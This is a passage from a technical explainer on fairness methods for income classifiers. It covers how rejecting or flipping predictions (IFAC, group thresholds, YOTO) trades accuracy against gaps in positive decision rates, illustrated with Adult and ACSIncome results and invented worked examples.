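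So the networks made the error rates more equal without lowering either group's accuracy on the cases they kept. In the main comparison on Adult, which used equalised odds, FAN also generally reduced the disparity more than two earlier methods that learn when to reject, and lost less accuracy. But these results concern error rates. For demographic parity on Adult, Yin and colleagues report how well the networks imitate the program and what gap the program can achieve at each level of rejection, but not the gap in positive decision rates that the networks achieve on test data.

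### An unusual version of Adult

The base classifier in these experiments had a test accuracy of 89.1 per cent and a 61-point gap in positive decision rates. That gap is more than three times the 16.7 points in *FFB*, and the accuracy is almost 4 points higher.

The data must differ from those for men and women in Adult, whose base rates are 19 points apart. A group's positive decision rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate, because each error adds or removes one "high" prediction. The two groups' error rates were 3.3 and 12.9 per cent, so if their positive decision rates were 61 points apart, their base rates must be at least 45 points apart.

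Other reported figures are also inconsistent with Adult. The training, validation and test sets add up to 55,768 records, but Adult has only 48,842. The overall accuracy is consistent with the two group accuracies only if the group described as men makes up about 21 per cent of the test set, whereas men are two thirds of Adult. Yin and colleagues do not explain these differences. Their results can still be used to compare FAN with other methods on the same records, but not with results from other studies on Adult.

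### Who counts in the positive decision rate?

Yin and colleagues also measure the gap differently from Schreuder and Chzhen. They divide a group's "high" predictions by all its members, including those whose cases the system rejected. To explain why, they describe a group with a positive decision rate of 30 per cent. The system rejects a tenth of the group, all of whom had negative predictions. The rate is still 30 per cent for the whole group, but rises to 33 per cent (30 out of 90) among those who kept a prediction. Yin and colleagues prefer the first figure because withholding negative predictions gives nobody a positive one.

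The two rates have a simple relationship:

rate among kept cases = rate over everyone / coverage

If coverage is the same in both groups, the gap is therefore zero on both measures or on neither. Coverage was equal in Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments, so their parity does not depend on which measure is used. When coverage differs, the two measures can give completely different results. The table uses the 200 invented people from the first section, where 42 of the 100 members of group A and 14 of the 100 members of group B are predicted "high".

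| Predictions rejected | Gap over everyone | Gap among kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 points | 28 points |
| Half of each group, at random | 14 points | 28 points |
| 28 "high" in group A | 0 | 5 points |
| 28 "high" in group A, 28 "low" in group B | 0 | 0 |
| 67 "low" in group B | 28 points | under 1 point |

Calculating positive rates over everyone treats a rejected person like someone with a negative prediction, so the gap between groups shrinks even when the system rejects people at random, and disappears when it rejects everyone. Calculating the rates over only the kept cases avoids this, but a developer can then make them nearly equal by withholding two thirds of group B's predictions, without giving anyone else in the group a positive prediction.

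The choice also affects how much rejection is needed. In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, rejecting 5.6 per cent of the better-off group reduces the gap to 5 points over everyone but only to about 7 among kept cases. If the system rejects nobody in the other group, it must reject 9.1 per cent of the better-off group to reduce the gap among kept cases to 5 points.

Yin and colleagues also describe a third option, for training data that include human decisions. Under this option, the positive decision rate counts a rejected person as positive if the human decision was positive. This comes closest to what people in each group would experience, but Adult and ACSIncome contain no human decisions.

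### What "no loss of accuracy" means

When Schreuder and Chzhen say accuracy recovers, they compare accuracy on the kept cases with the base classifier's accuracy on all cases. The rule with rejection is therefore scored on people who are easier to classify. The result differs when both are compared at equal coverage, as in the invented population of men and women.

| Share rejected | Accuracy, uncertainty-only rejection | Gap, uncertainty-only rejection | Accuracy, rejection with parity |
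|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 11.3 points | 84.4% |
| 2% | 85.7% | 11.5 points | 85.1% |
| 5% | 86.7% | 11.8 points | 86.1% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 12.5 points | 87.7% |
| 15% | 89.9% | 13.2 points | 89.2% |

Without rejection, requiring equal positive rates (parity) lowers accuracy from 85.0 to 84.4 per cent. Rejecting slightly under 2 per cent of cases brings it back to 85, so there is no loss compared with the rule that has neither parity nor rejection. But rejection also makes the rule without parity more accurate, and that rule stays 0.6 or 0.7 points ahead at every level of rejection.

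Part of this loss comes from flipping predictions, and part from rejecting some that are more certain than others the system keeps. With 5 per cent rejected, the rule with parity is 86.1 per cent accurate on the people it keeps, while the base classifier's original predictions for the same people would be 86.3 per cent accurate. The improvement over 85 per cent therefore comes entirely from which people are rejected.

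Schreuder and Chzhen compared their procedure on Adult with a base classifier that rejects nobody, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy is lost by requiring equal positive rates at a given coverage. A comparison with a base classifier that rejects cases based only on uncertainty, at the same coverage, would have shown this. The same caution applies to the high accuracy that O'Neill and Costello report for the half of Adult on which their method makes predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that a model that may reject almost everything can easily achieve an optimal score while making no prediction for most people.

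The way a study counts errors can make the gain look larger still. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, divide the errors on kept cases by the total number of cases, so a rejection counts the same as a correct prediction. In the table's row for 10 per cent rejection, the error rate with parity is 12.3 per cent of kept cases but 11.1 per cent of all cases. At a fixed coverage, the same rule has the lowest error by either count, since one is a constant multiple of the other, but the two counts are not comparable across different levels of coverage. Their method can combine parity with a limit on rejection if some rule satisfies both, though their experiments on a sample of 2,000 Adult records present the two as separate examples.

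Schreuder and Chzhen write that the gain in accuracy requires rejecting cases, and that whether this trade-off is reasonable depends on the application. They also assume that whoever decides the rejected cases does so accurately and fairly, and warn developers not to overlook this assumption. With 10 per cent of cases rejected, a lender with 10,000 applicants would still have 1,000 to decide. The 87.7 per cent accuracy in the table does not include those decisions.

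## What happens when predictions judged unfair are rejected or flipped?

The methods described so far use a person's group and estimated probability of a high income to choose whose prediction to reject or flip, but they don't test whether a particular prediction looks like discrimination. The Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC), which Lenders and colleagues presented in 2024, does. It adds two fairness checks to the usual check for uncertainty and works with any base classifier that outputs probabilities. When it rejects a prediction as unfair, it gives the reasons to the person who takes over the case.

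*A Fair Selective Classifier to Put Humans in the Loop* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a married white woman in her sixties. She has a high school diploma and works 40 to 49 hours a week in sales for a private employer. The base classifier predicts, with a probability of 74 per cent, that she has a low income.

### Finding subgroups with lopsided predictions

IFAC first looks for small subgroups whose members nearly all get the same prediction. It runs the base classifier on a set of validation records and searches the results with Apriori, an algorithm originally designed to find products that shoppers often buy together. Here the "products" are facts about a person. A rule links a combination of facts to a prediction, for example:

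female, aged 60 to 69, works in sales → low income

In the experiments, a rule had to match at least 1 per cent of the records searched, and at least 85 per cent of the subgroup had to get the prediction. IFAC then measures how much the sensitive part of the rule (here "female") matters, using a quantity called selective lift:

selective lift = share of the subgroup with this prediction − share of the comparison group with this prediction

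The comparison group is everyone who matches the rest of the rule but not its sensitive part. The base classifier predicts a low income for 90 per cent of women in their sixties who work in sales, but for only 40 per cent of people of the same age and occupation who are not women. The selective lift is therefore 50 percentage points.

A rule qualifies only if the difference between the two shares is statistically significant (p below 0.01) and fewer than half of the comparison group get the prediction. The second condition means the usual prediction reverses when the sensitive part changes. The rule about women in sales qualifies because most of the comparison group is predicted to have a high income. A subgroup with 95 per cent "low" predictions would not qualify if the comparison group had 60 per cent, since "low" would be the usual prediction for both. Because the subgroup's share is at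 least 85 per cent and the comparison group's is below 50, every qualifying rule has a selective lift of more than 35 percentage points.

The search covers each sex, each race and each combination of the two, including white men, whom Lenders and colleagues treat as the favoured group. For white men, IFAC looks for rules that lead to "high" predictions, such as one about white men with a master's degree. It can therefore judge a white man's "high" prediction unfair if similar people from other groups rarely get one.

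### Comparing one person with similar people

Subgroup rules can leave out relevant details about individuals. The rule about women in sales, for example, ignores education and working hours, which could explain why a particular woman has a low income. IFAC therefore applies a second check, called situation testing, to everyone whose prediction matches a rule. The name comes from a legal method for exposing discrimination by comparing how people who differ in a protected characteristic are treated in the same situation.

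IFAC searches the training data for the k white men most similar to the person and the k most similar people from all other groups. It then compares how many in each set have a high income:

discrimination score = (high earners among the k white men − high earners among the k others) / k

(The formula printed in the main paper uses the white men in both terms, so the score would always be zero. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the correct version.)

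In the main experiments k was 10, and a prediction failed if the score was above 0.3, meaning that the ten white men included at least four more high earners than the ten other people. The example of the woman in sales uses only three people on each side, all with a high school diploma and a private employer.

| Compared with | Marital status | Weekly hours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | Married | 40–49 | High |
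| White man | Married | 40–49 | High |
| White man | Divorced | 40–49 | Low |
| Other person | Married | 40–49 | Low |
| Other person | Widowed | 40–49 | Low |
| Other person | Married | 30–39 | Low |

Two of the three white men have a high income and none of the others do, so the score is 2/3 and the prediction fails this check. IFAC judges a prediction unfair only if it fails both checks, as this one does.

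### Keep, reject or flip

What happens next depends on how confident the base classifier is.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Judged fair | Keep | Reject |
| Judged unfair | Reject | Flip |

The top row is ordinary rejection based only on uncertainty. In the bottom row, IFAC passes a confident but unfair prediction to a person, because there is reason to doubt it but not enough to reverse it automatically. It flips an unfair prediction if the classifier was unsure, which Lenders and colleagues argue is safe because the prediction was probably wrong anyway.

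That argument holds only for predictions made with confidence very close to 50 per cent. By the earlier formula, flipping a prediction made with 74 per cent confidence loses 0.48 correct predictions on average. However, IFAC flips only the least confident of the unfair predictions.

"Confident" has a different cut-off in each row. IFAC sets both cut-offs on a second set of validation records, using the coverage the developer wants and the unfair-reject weight, which is the largest share of the rejection budget that may go to predictions judged unfair. With N validation records:

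total rejections = (1 − coverage) × N

rejections for unfairness = the smaller of (weight × total rejections) and the number of predictions judged unfair

rejections for uncertainty = total rejections − rejections for unfairness

If there are more unfair predictions than the budget allows, IFAC rejects the most confident ones and flips the rest. The table shows the result for 1,000 validation records with 80 per cent coverage and a weight of 1.

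| Judged unfair | Rejected as unfair | Flipped | Rejected as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | 200 | 60 | 0 |

IFAC rejected the prediction for the woman in sales because it was above the cut-off for unfair predictions. Rejection based only on uncertainty, with the earlier example's cut-off of 0.68, would have kept it.

### How reliable are the fairness checks?

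Comparisons between so few people are noisy. Suppose half of the comparable people in each group have a high income, so there is no real difference between the groups. With ten people on each side and a threshold of 0.3, about 6 per cent of people would fail the second check by chance. With three people on each side, as in the example of the woman in sales, the figure would be 34 per cent. The subgroup rules offer some protection, because IFAC applies the second check only to people whose prediction matches a rule. But Apriori tries many combinations of facts, so some rules will also pass by chance.

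The people selected for comparison may not be very similar either. Lenders examined this on Adult by looking at the ten neighbours chosen for a married 44-year-old government employee with a doctorate. The original similarity measure chose ten government employees, but only six had a doctorate. A measure that learns which features matter most for income chose ten people with doctorates, but only four worked for the government. The more features a dataset has, the harder it is to match all of them. Lenders concludes that situation testing should only support a human auditor, who can judge whether the neighbours are similar enough.

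IFAC can flag a justified difference as unfair when it matches people poorly. In one case that Lenders and colleagues present, IFAC rejected a "low" prediction for a Black woman in management because many white men it treated as similar had high incomes. But she worked part-time, and many of those men had more education and worked longer hours.

Situation testing can also miss discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that it changes a person's sex while holding everything else fixed, although sex may have affected the other features too. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Standard situation testing compares her with men who have a similar salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri use an assumed causal model to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796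 and a balance of 13,852, and compare her with men like that. Their method found more cases of possible discrimination in their experiments. However, it needs a model of how sex affects each feature, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for such a model. Their objection to situation testing also applies to IFAC. If discrimination keeps a woman out of management, IFAC will compare her with white men who are not managers and may find nothing wrong.

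The subgroup rules describe what the classifier predicts, while situation testing uses the incomes recorded in the training data. A classifier can therefore fail both checks by accurately reproducing a difference in pay. None of the three people outside the favoured group who most resembled the woman in sales had a high income. This is partly why her prediction was judged unfair, but it also suggests that "low" was correct.

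### A prototype with looser settings

Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti (2025), in *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, describe a prototype interface for examining IFAC's decisions. They trained a random forest on 9,600 income records and applied IFAC to 1,200 others. They used five neighbours on each side instead of ten and lowered the threshold for the discrimination score to 0.2. In the case described above, where there is no real difference, 17 per cent of people would fail by chance with these settings, almost three times as many as before. However, the rules were stricter, with a selective lift of more than 40 points.

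One rule covered white women with an associate degree (usually a two-year college qualification) who worked more than 50 hours a week. The classifier predicted a low income for all of them, but for only 32 per cent of the comparison group. The four women in the test data who matched the rule also failed the second check. IFAC rejected three of the predictions and flipped the fourth, which had a discrimination score of 0.6 and a confidence of only 52 per cent.

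The flip suggests that more than 18 per cent of the validation predictions failed both checks and so counted as unfair. Coverage was 80 per cent and the weight was 0.9, so IFAC could reject up to 18 per cent of cases as unfair. It flips predictions only when there are too many unfair ones to reject within that limit, apart from the occasional new case with lower confidence than any in the validation data.

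One of the three rejected predictions was for a married woman in her fifties who worked in medical services. Her discrimination score was 0.8, but most of her neighbours outside the favoured group differed from her in age, and some of the white men differed in age, type of employer or occupation. The interface highlights such differences in orange. Users of the prototype can view these comparisons but cannot change a prediction or see how a change would affect the gap. The paper reports no new results on accuracy or the gap.

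### The results on ACSIncome

The main evidence comes from the ACSIncome test described earlier, in which Lenders and colleagues compared IFAC with uncertainty-only rejection. Both had a target coverage of 80 per cent, and IFAC's unfair-reject weight was 1, so it could use the whole rejection budget for unfair predictions. The gap is again measured across the six groups and includes only people who kept a prediction, even if it was flipped.

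| Model | Accuracy, no rejection | Accuracy, uncertainty-only | Accuracy, IFAC | Gap, no rejection | Gap, uncertainty-only | Gap, IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% | 83% | 80% | 34 points | 38 points | 27 points |
| Neural network | 80% | 86% | 83% | 34 points | 37 points | 27 points |
| XGBoost | 81% | 87% | 84% | 34 points | 38 points | 27 points |

With every model, IFAC was 3 points less accurate than uncertainty-only rejection, but its gap was 10 or 11 points smaller. Error rates were also more equal. The range of false negative rates was 20 to 29 points with IFAC, about half the range with uncertainty-only rejection and also smaller than with no rejection. The range of false positive rates fell too, to between 9 and 14 points.

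Most of the original gap remained because IFAC is not designed to bring the gap to a particular size. It detects different outcomes among similar people, so it mostly leaves unchanged the part of the gap that comes from differences in education, occupation or working hours. A developer who wants demographic parity would need another method, such as group thresholds.

The benefits were smaller on a second dataset, of criminal cases in Wisconsin, where a positive prediction is that the defendant will not reoffend. IFAC was as accurate as uncertainty-only rejection, but its gap between racial groups was only 4 points smaller with the random forest, 2 points smaller with the neural network and no smaller with XGBoost. Lenders and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict definition of unfairness. When they lowered the threshold for the discrimination score to zero, the random forest's positive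 decision rates became nearly equal across groups.

### Where the three points of accuracy went

IFAC is less accurate than uncertainty-only rejection because its rejections for unfairness and uncertainty share one budget. For every prediction it rejects as unfair, it keeps an uncertain one that it would otherwise have rejected, and the uncertain one is more likely to be wrong.

The random forest gets about 220 out of 1,000 predictions wrong. Both methods reject about 200 of the 1,000, but they remove different numbers of errors.

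| Per 1,000 people | Errors among the 200 rejected | Errors among the 800 kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-only | 84 | 136 | 83% |
| IFAC | 60 | 160 | 80% |

About 42 per cent of the predictions rejected by the standard rule were wrong, compared with about 30 per cent of those rejected by IFAC. For the other two models, the figures are 43 or 44 per cent for the standard rule and 31 or 32 per cent for IFAC. These calculations assume that IFAC flipped few or no predictions, because the published rates do not separate the effects of rejections and flips. At this weight, IFAC should flip predictions only if it judges more than a fifth of them unfair.

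A method that rejects confident predictions will likely lose some accuracy. The woman in sales had an estimated 26 per cent chance of a high income, so rejecting her "low" prediction would remove an error about a quarter of the time. Rejecting a prediction made with 52 per cent confidence would remove one almost half the time.

Whether the three points count as a loss depends on the baseline. Compared with the base classifier, IFAC raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points and narrowed the gap by 7. Even a 30 per cent error rate among the rejected cases is higher than the 22 per cent among all the random forest's predictions, so rejecting them raised accuracy on the rest. But IFAC's accuracy excludes the fifth of people whose cases it rejected, while the base classifier's covers everyone.

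If a lender already has staff review the 20 per cent of applications its model is least certain about, switching to IFAC would make its automatic decisions about 3 percentage points less accurate. A lender that currently automates every decision would gain accuracy but need people to decide a fifth of its cases.

The experiment does not show whether another method could have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. Lenders and colleagues did not compare IFAC with group thresholds. They also left out Schreuder and Chzhen's method, explaining that it works only with a single sensitive attribute with two values. In theory, a method designed only to balance accuracy against the gap should do better than IFAC on those two measures, because IFAC also chooses cases by comparing individuals. In return, IFAC provides a reason for each rejection.

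### Why the gap narrowed from the top

A gap can narrow because the highest rate falls, the lowest rate rises, or both. The table shows each group's positive decision rate, first with no rejection and then with IFAC.

| Group | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% → 36% | 40% → 33% | 42% → 32% |
| White women | 17% → 20% | 15% → 15% | 13% → 15% |
| Black men | 17% → 16% | 14% → 12% | 14% → 12% |
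| Black women | 9% → 9% | 7% → 7% | 8% → 6% |
| Men of other races | 18% → 17% | 15% → 12% | 19% → 16% |
| Women of other races | 13% → 15% | 16% → 15% | 13% → 13% |

The gap between white men, who had the highest rate, and Black women, who had the lowest, narrowed entirely because white men's rate fell. Black women's rate stayed the same with two models and fell by 2 points with XGBoost.

The fall for white men is much larger than the standard errors of 2 points. The fall for Black women is 2 points, no larger than the standard error of either figure. For people of other races, the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the small changes in their rates are little evidence of a real difference.

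The search for favouritism probably explains much of the fall. The odds formula from the section on uncertainty-only rejection implies that a white man's "high" prediction was about three quarters as likely to be kept as a "low" one with the random forest and the neural network, and about two thirds as likely with XGBoost. Flips from "high" to "low" would have the same effect on the rates. For white women, the random forest's "high" predictions were about 1.2 times as likely to be kept as its "low" ones.

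Compared with uncertainty-only rejection, IFAC gave Black women a positive decision rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher and white men a rate 7 to 9 points lower. Against this baseline, between two thirds and four fifths of the narrowing came from the lower rate for white men. The rest came from avoiding the fall in Black women's rate, which uncertainty-only rejection had lowered to between 3 and 5 per cent.

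With the random forest, IFAC lowered the false negative rate for Black women from 60 to 49 per cent, although their positive decision rate did not change. This can happen when IFAC withholds wrong "low" predictions. Out of 100 Black women, about 11 have a high income, and the random forest wrongly predicts a low income for six or seven of them. Withholding the predictions for two or three of those women is enough to lower the rate to 49 per cent. These women still do not get a "high" prediction, and whether they get a better decision depends on the person who reviews their case.

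The improvement varied across models and groups. Black women's false negative rate also fell with the neural network, from 69 to 60 per cent, but stayed at 62 per cent with XGBoost. Black men's rate rose from 57 to 61 per cent with XGBoost and was unchanged with the other two models, although Lenders and colleagues write that IFAC lowers false negative rates for groups such as women and Black people. The standard errors for these groups are around 10 percentage points, so even the larger changes are uncertain.

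### Is this levelling down?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making a better-off group worse off. They are mainly concerned with cases in which the loss helps no one else. A measure that counts only the difference between groups shows an improvement whether the better-off group loses or the worse-off group gains. They argue that levelling down harms people needlessly and fails to improve the lives of those whom fairness methods are meant to help.

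IFAC's results partly fit this description, since white men's positive decision rate fell while Black women's did not rise. But when IFAC rejects a white man's "high" prediction, a person still has to decide his case, so he has not been refused anything. Some of these "high" predictions were also wrong. Among low-earning white men who kept a prediction, the share with a wrong "high" prediction fell by 6 to 8 points. But the share of high-earning white men with a wrong "low" prediction rose by 1 to 4 points, and was 11 to 13 points higher than with uncertainty-only rejection.

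A clearer case is the experiment described earlier from *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* Across four census tasks, including ACSIncome, group thresholds meant to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both in the worst-off group and in the whole population. The paper concludes that the method levels down, because the losses were no more concentrated in any one group than chance variation between runs would explain. IFAC, by contrast, was more accurate on the cases it kept than the base classifier was on all cases.

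IFAC's shared budget is another reason to check whose predictions were rejected or flipped. Rejecting a white man's "high" prediction uses up a review that could have gone to a Black woman with a doubtful "low" one. A developer who mainly wanted to help the groups with low rates could search only for rules that lead to "low" predictions. More of those groups' cases might then reach a reviewer, but white men's rate would probably stay higher and the measured gap would look worse.

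Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of minimising the difference between groups. With a minimum positive decision rate of 15 per cent, for example, Black women and women of other races would fall below it with the random forest before any rejection. With IFAC, women of other races would just reach it, though their 2-point rise is well within the standard error. Black women would still be 6 points short, and the fall in white men's rate would not affect the result.

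## How strong should the intervention be?

The IFAC results on ACSIncome come from a single setting, with 80 per cent coverage and an unfair-reject weight of 1. A developer can change both numbers, and one who flips predictions can similarly widen the band or move the group thresholds further apart. Each setting gives a different accuracy and gap, so someone has to choose one.

### IFAC's two dials

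Coverage determines how many predictions IFAC rejects in total. The weight limits how many of those rejections can go to predictions IFAC judges unfair, and IFAC flips the rest of the predictions it judges unfair. The table applies the counting formula from the previous section to a case where IFAC judges 1,500 of 10,000 validation predictions unfair.

| Coverage | Weight | Rejected as unfair | Rejected as uncertain | Flipped |
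|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 125 | 375 | 1,375 |
| 100% | Any | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

The effect of a given weight depends on the coverage. At 80 per cent coverage, every weight from 0.75 to 1 gives the same result, because the budget is large enough to reject all 1,500 unfair predictions. At full coverage the weight has no effect, since there are no rejections to share out. A weight of 0.25 at 80 per cent coverage treats the unfair predictions the same way as a weight of 1 at 95 per cent, and differs only in also sending 1,500 uncertain cases to people.

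In every row, IFAC rejects or flips all 1,500 unfair predictions. The two settings affect whether each one is rejected or flipped, but not the total. A developer who wants a weaker intervention has to change the fairness checks, for example by raising the discrimination score at which a prediction fails. Lowering that score makes the intervention stronger, as in the Wisconsin experiment described earlier.

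### What the published curves show

Lenders and colleagues varied coverage and weight on ACSIncome and plotted the resulting accuracy and gap. They give exact figures only for 80 per cent coverage with a weight of 1, so the curves show the direction of each change more reliably than its size.

Accuracy on the kept cases fell as coverage rose for both IFAC and uncertainty-only rejection, and uncertainty-only rejection was more accurate at every coverage and weight tested. Lower weights, which mean more flips, narrowed the gap further but also lowered accuracy, and both effects were larger at high coverage. The pattern was the same for all three models and for the Wisconsin data.

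In the worked case at 80 per cent coverage, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 adds 1,000 flips, which should lower accuracy, and frees 1,000 rejections for uncertain predictions, which should raise it. Accuracy falls at lower weights in the published curves, which implies that the flips have the larger effect.

The effect of the weight cannot keep growing up to full coverage, because the curves for different weights meet there. In the worked case, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 adds 1,125 flips at 85 per cent coverage but only 375 at 95 per cent. However, those 375 predictions are more confident, so flipping each one loses more accuracy.

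At full coverage, uncertainty-only rejection is the same as the base classifier. IFAC would still flip every prediction it flagged as unfair, and would probably be less accurate than the base classifier. A developer with no staff to review cases would therefore be using IFAC only to flip predictions, and should compare it with group thresholds.

### A procedure for choosing

It makes sense to settle coverage first. Rejecting more uncertain cases usually raises accuracy on the rest, so the limit has to be based on how many cases people can review properly. If staff can review 2,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each month, coverage should be at least 80 per cent. A target of 81 per cent would allow for chance variation, because a cut-off set on 10,000 validation cases will reject about 110 too many or too few in some months.

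The developer then runs each candidate setting on validation data at that coverage and records its accuracy and gap. The candidates can come from different methods. For group thresholds without rejection, the developer can search a grid of combinations, as Wilms and Heitz did on Adult. With 100 possible thresholds per group, there are 10,000 combinations for two groups but a trillion for six, so a developer with that many groups has to search more selectively.

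The table shows six invented settings, all with 80 per cent coverage.

| Setting | Accuracy on kept cases | Gap | Accuracy lost per point of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.0% | 38 points | – |
| B | 82.6% | 34 points | 0.10 |
| C | 81.9% | 35 points | Dropped |
| D | 81.8% | 30 points | 0.20 |
| E | 80.4% | 26 points | 0.35 |
| F | 78.0% | 22 points | 0.60 |

The comparison leaves out setting C because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The last column shows how much accuracy each remaining setting loses per point of gap closed, relative to the setting before it. Moving from B to D, for example, loses 0.8 points of accuracy and closes 4 points of the gap, which is a ratio of 0.20.

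The developer should keep moving down the table as long as the accuracy lost at the next step, per point of gap closed, is acceptable to them. Someone willing to lose 0.25 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point would stop at D. With 8,000 automatic predictions a month, that means accepting up to 20 more wrong ones for each point. Choosing D therefore implies that narrowing the gap by one point is worth between 0.20 and 0.35 points of accuracy. A developer who picked D because the numbers looked reasonable can check whether they would defend that valuation.

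On a measured curve of accuracy against fairness, one step up in intervention strength sometimes loses more accuracy per point of fairness gained than the next step does. The developer can then skip the setting between the two steps, because it is never the best choice at any fixed rate of trading accuracy for fairness.

The published results show the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for one change, from uncertainty-only rejection to IFAC. With the random forest, this change lowered accuracy by 3 points and narrowed the gap by 11 points, a loss of about 0.27 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. The ratio was 0.30 for the neural network and 0.27 for XGBoost. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratios could be roughly a third lower or higher.

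Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what is lost by intervening. Wilms and Heitz instead use the decision-maker's own payoff. In their synthetic example, a correct positive decision earns 1, a wrong one loses 0.5 and a negative decision earns nothing. Without any fairness aim, the best threshold is then one third, because a positive decision that is correct with probability p has an expected payoff of p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5, which is positive whenever p is above 1/3. A lender with this payoff who drew the curve in terms of accuracy would start from the wrong threshold and misjudge how much payoff is lost at every step.

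The last step is to test the chosen setting on records not used for training or selection. The setting that scores best among many probably does so partly by luck, so its validation figures will be too favourable. The developer should report both accuracy and gap with confidence intervals. If the result is disappointing, choosing again using the same test records would make the test figures too favourable as well.

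### How certain is the curve itself?

A curve from a finite set of records can differ noticeably from the curve for the whole population. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show two curves for the same model on different random test sets. One looks clearly worse over part of the range, although only the people in the sample differ. They propose a way to draw a confidence band around the curve.

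A neural network can be trained with a penalty on the gap. A larger penalty weight gives a smaller gap and lower accuracy, and developers usually train a separate network for each weight. Taufiq and colleagues instead train one network that takes the penalty weight as an extra input and sees many weights during training. The developer can then enter any weight and get the corresponding classifier. Training with this technique, called YOTO ("You Only Train Once"), took about 105 minutes, while most other methods needed 40 networks that each took 85 to 100 minutes.

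The band uses records held out from training. For accuracy, one of the formulas they use is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives this margin on either side of the measured value:

margin = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

Here n is the number of held-out records and α is the accepted chance of error. With a tenth of Adult held out (about 4,900 records) and α = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. For the positive decision rates of women and Black people in that sample, the margins are 3.4 and 6.3 points. These margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality requires almost no assumptions. The usual approximate interval for accuracy would be about half as wide.

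The upper edge of the band follows from such margins. If a classifier is at least 84 per cent accurate and has a gap of at most 12 points, then the smallest gap achievable at 84 per cent accuracy is at most 12 points. This holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network makes the band too high.

The lower edge is harder to set, because a better model might have a smaller gap than any the developer has seen. Taufiq and colleagues train two additional ordinary networks and, if either has a better trade-off than the YOTO network, they lower the edge by the largest difference. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the YOTO network's shortfall shrinks as training data grows, but setting the lower edge still depends partly on judgement.

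A setting above the band is probably wasteful, since some other model could have a smaller gap without losing accuracy. Across Adult and three other datasets, with three fairness measures, 45 per cent of the settings from an adversarial training method were above the band, compared with 35 per cent for a method applied after training and 2 per cent for ordinary networks trained separately for each penalty weight. At most 3 per cent of any method's settings were below the band, which suggests that the lower edge was rarely too high. None of the YOTO network's settings were above the band, but this is weak evidence for the network because the band was built around it.

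The guarantee applies to each setting separately, not to the whole curve at once, so a developer who looks at forty settings should expect the true value to be outside the band for some of them. The band also assumes that the classifier makes a prediction for everyone, so using rejection would require a separate band for each level of coverage.

These margins are large compared with the accuracy lost in the first reductions of the gap. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, closing the first 5.6 points of the gap lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. Comparing both rules on the same records gives a more precise estimate, because the rules disagree about only 2.5 per cent of people. Even so, with 4,900 records the margin would be about 0.4 points. A developer could tell that any loss of accuracy from the first reductions was small, but could not confirm that there was one.

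### Changing the setting later

A company may have to change its setting after launch. Sakata and Fukuchi describe a company that chooses a tolerated gap to match current guidelines, then faces stricter guidelines several months later. If fairness was built into training with a fixed penalty, the company has to retrain the model.

Adjusting the strength of the intervention is easy with group thresholds, because only the thresholds have to move. The gap shrinks steadily as the slope t in the threshold formula rises, so a program can find the smallest t that reduces the gap enough by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. For 10,000 records, this takes about 14 rounds of counting positive predictions. IFAC is also easy to adjust, since changing its coverage or weight only requires recalculating two confidence cut-offs on the second validation set, without retraining or searching for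 subgroups again.

A YOTO network also allows such changes, but Sakata and Fukuchi note that it typically must be about twice as wide as an ordinary network to perform as well, which makes every prediction require more computation. In their tests on Adult, reported earlier, YOTO also covered the smallest area of the five methods. Taufiq and colleagues found that it generally matched the best alternatives, but they had to lower the band for two of their twelve curves, both for Adult. On this dataset, at least, ordinary group thresholds seem the better way to keep the setting adjustable.

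### Zero gap, a fixed tolerance or a ratio

A developer can set a target for the gap and accept whatever accuracy is lost, instead of deciding how much accuracy each point of gap is worth. The obvious target is zero. The last few points before zero lose the most accuracy, but the loss has the upper limit described earlier, about a third of a point of accuracy per point of gap for women in Adult. Anyone willing to give up more accuracy than that to close a point of gap should go all the way to parity.

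A second option is a fixed tolerance, such as the five points in the AIF360 example. Taufiq and colleagues argue against using the same tolerance for every dataset, because meeting it reduces accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. They compare a community where crime rates are the same for all racial groups with one where historical factors have made them unequal. A 10-point tolerance would reduce accuracy far more in the second.

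This is a good reason to look at the curve before setting a limit, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be. If discrimination caused the difference between the groups, a tolerance that rises with the accuracy lost by complying would be most lenient where the discrimination had been worst. Taufiq and colleagues call the settings inside their band "permissible" only in the technical sense that the data cannot show them to be wasteful, and this can include a setting with a very large gap.

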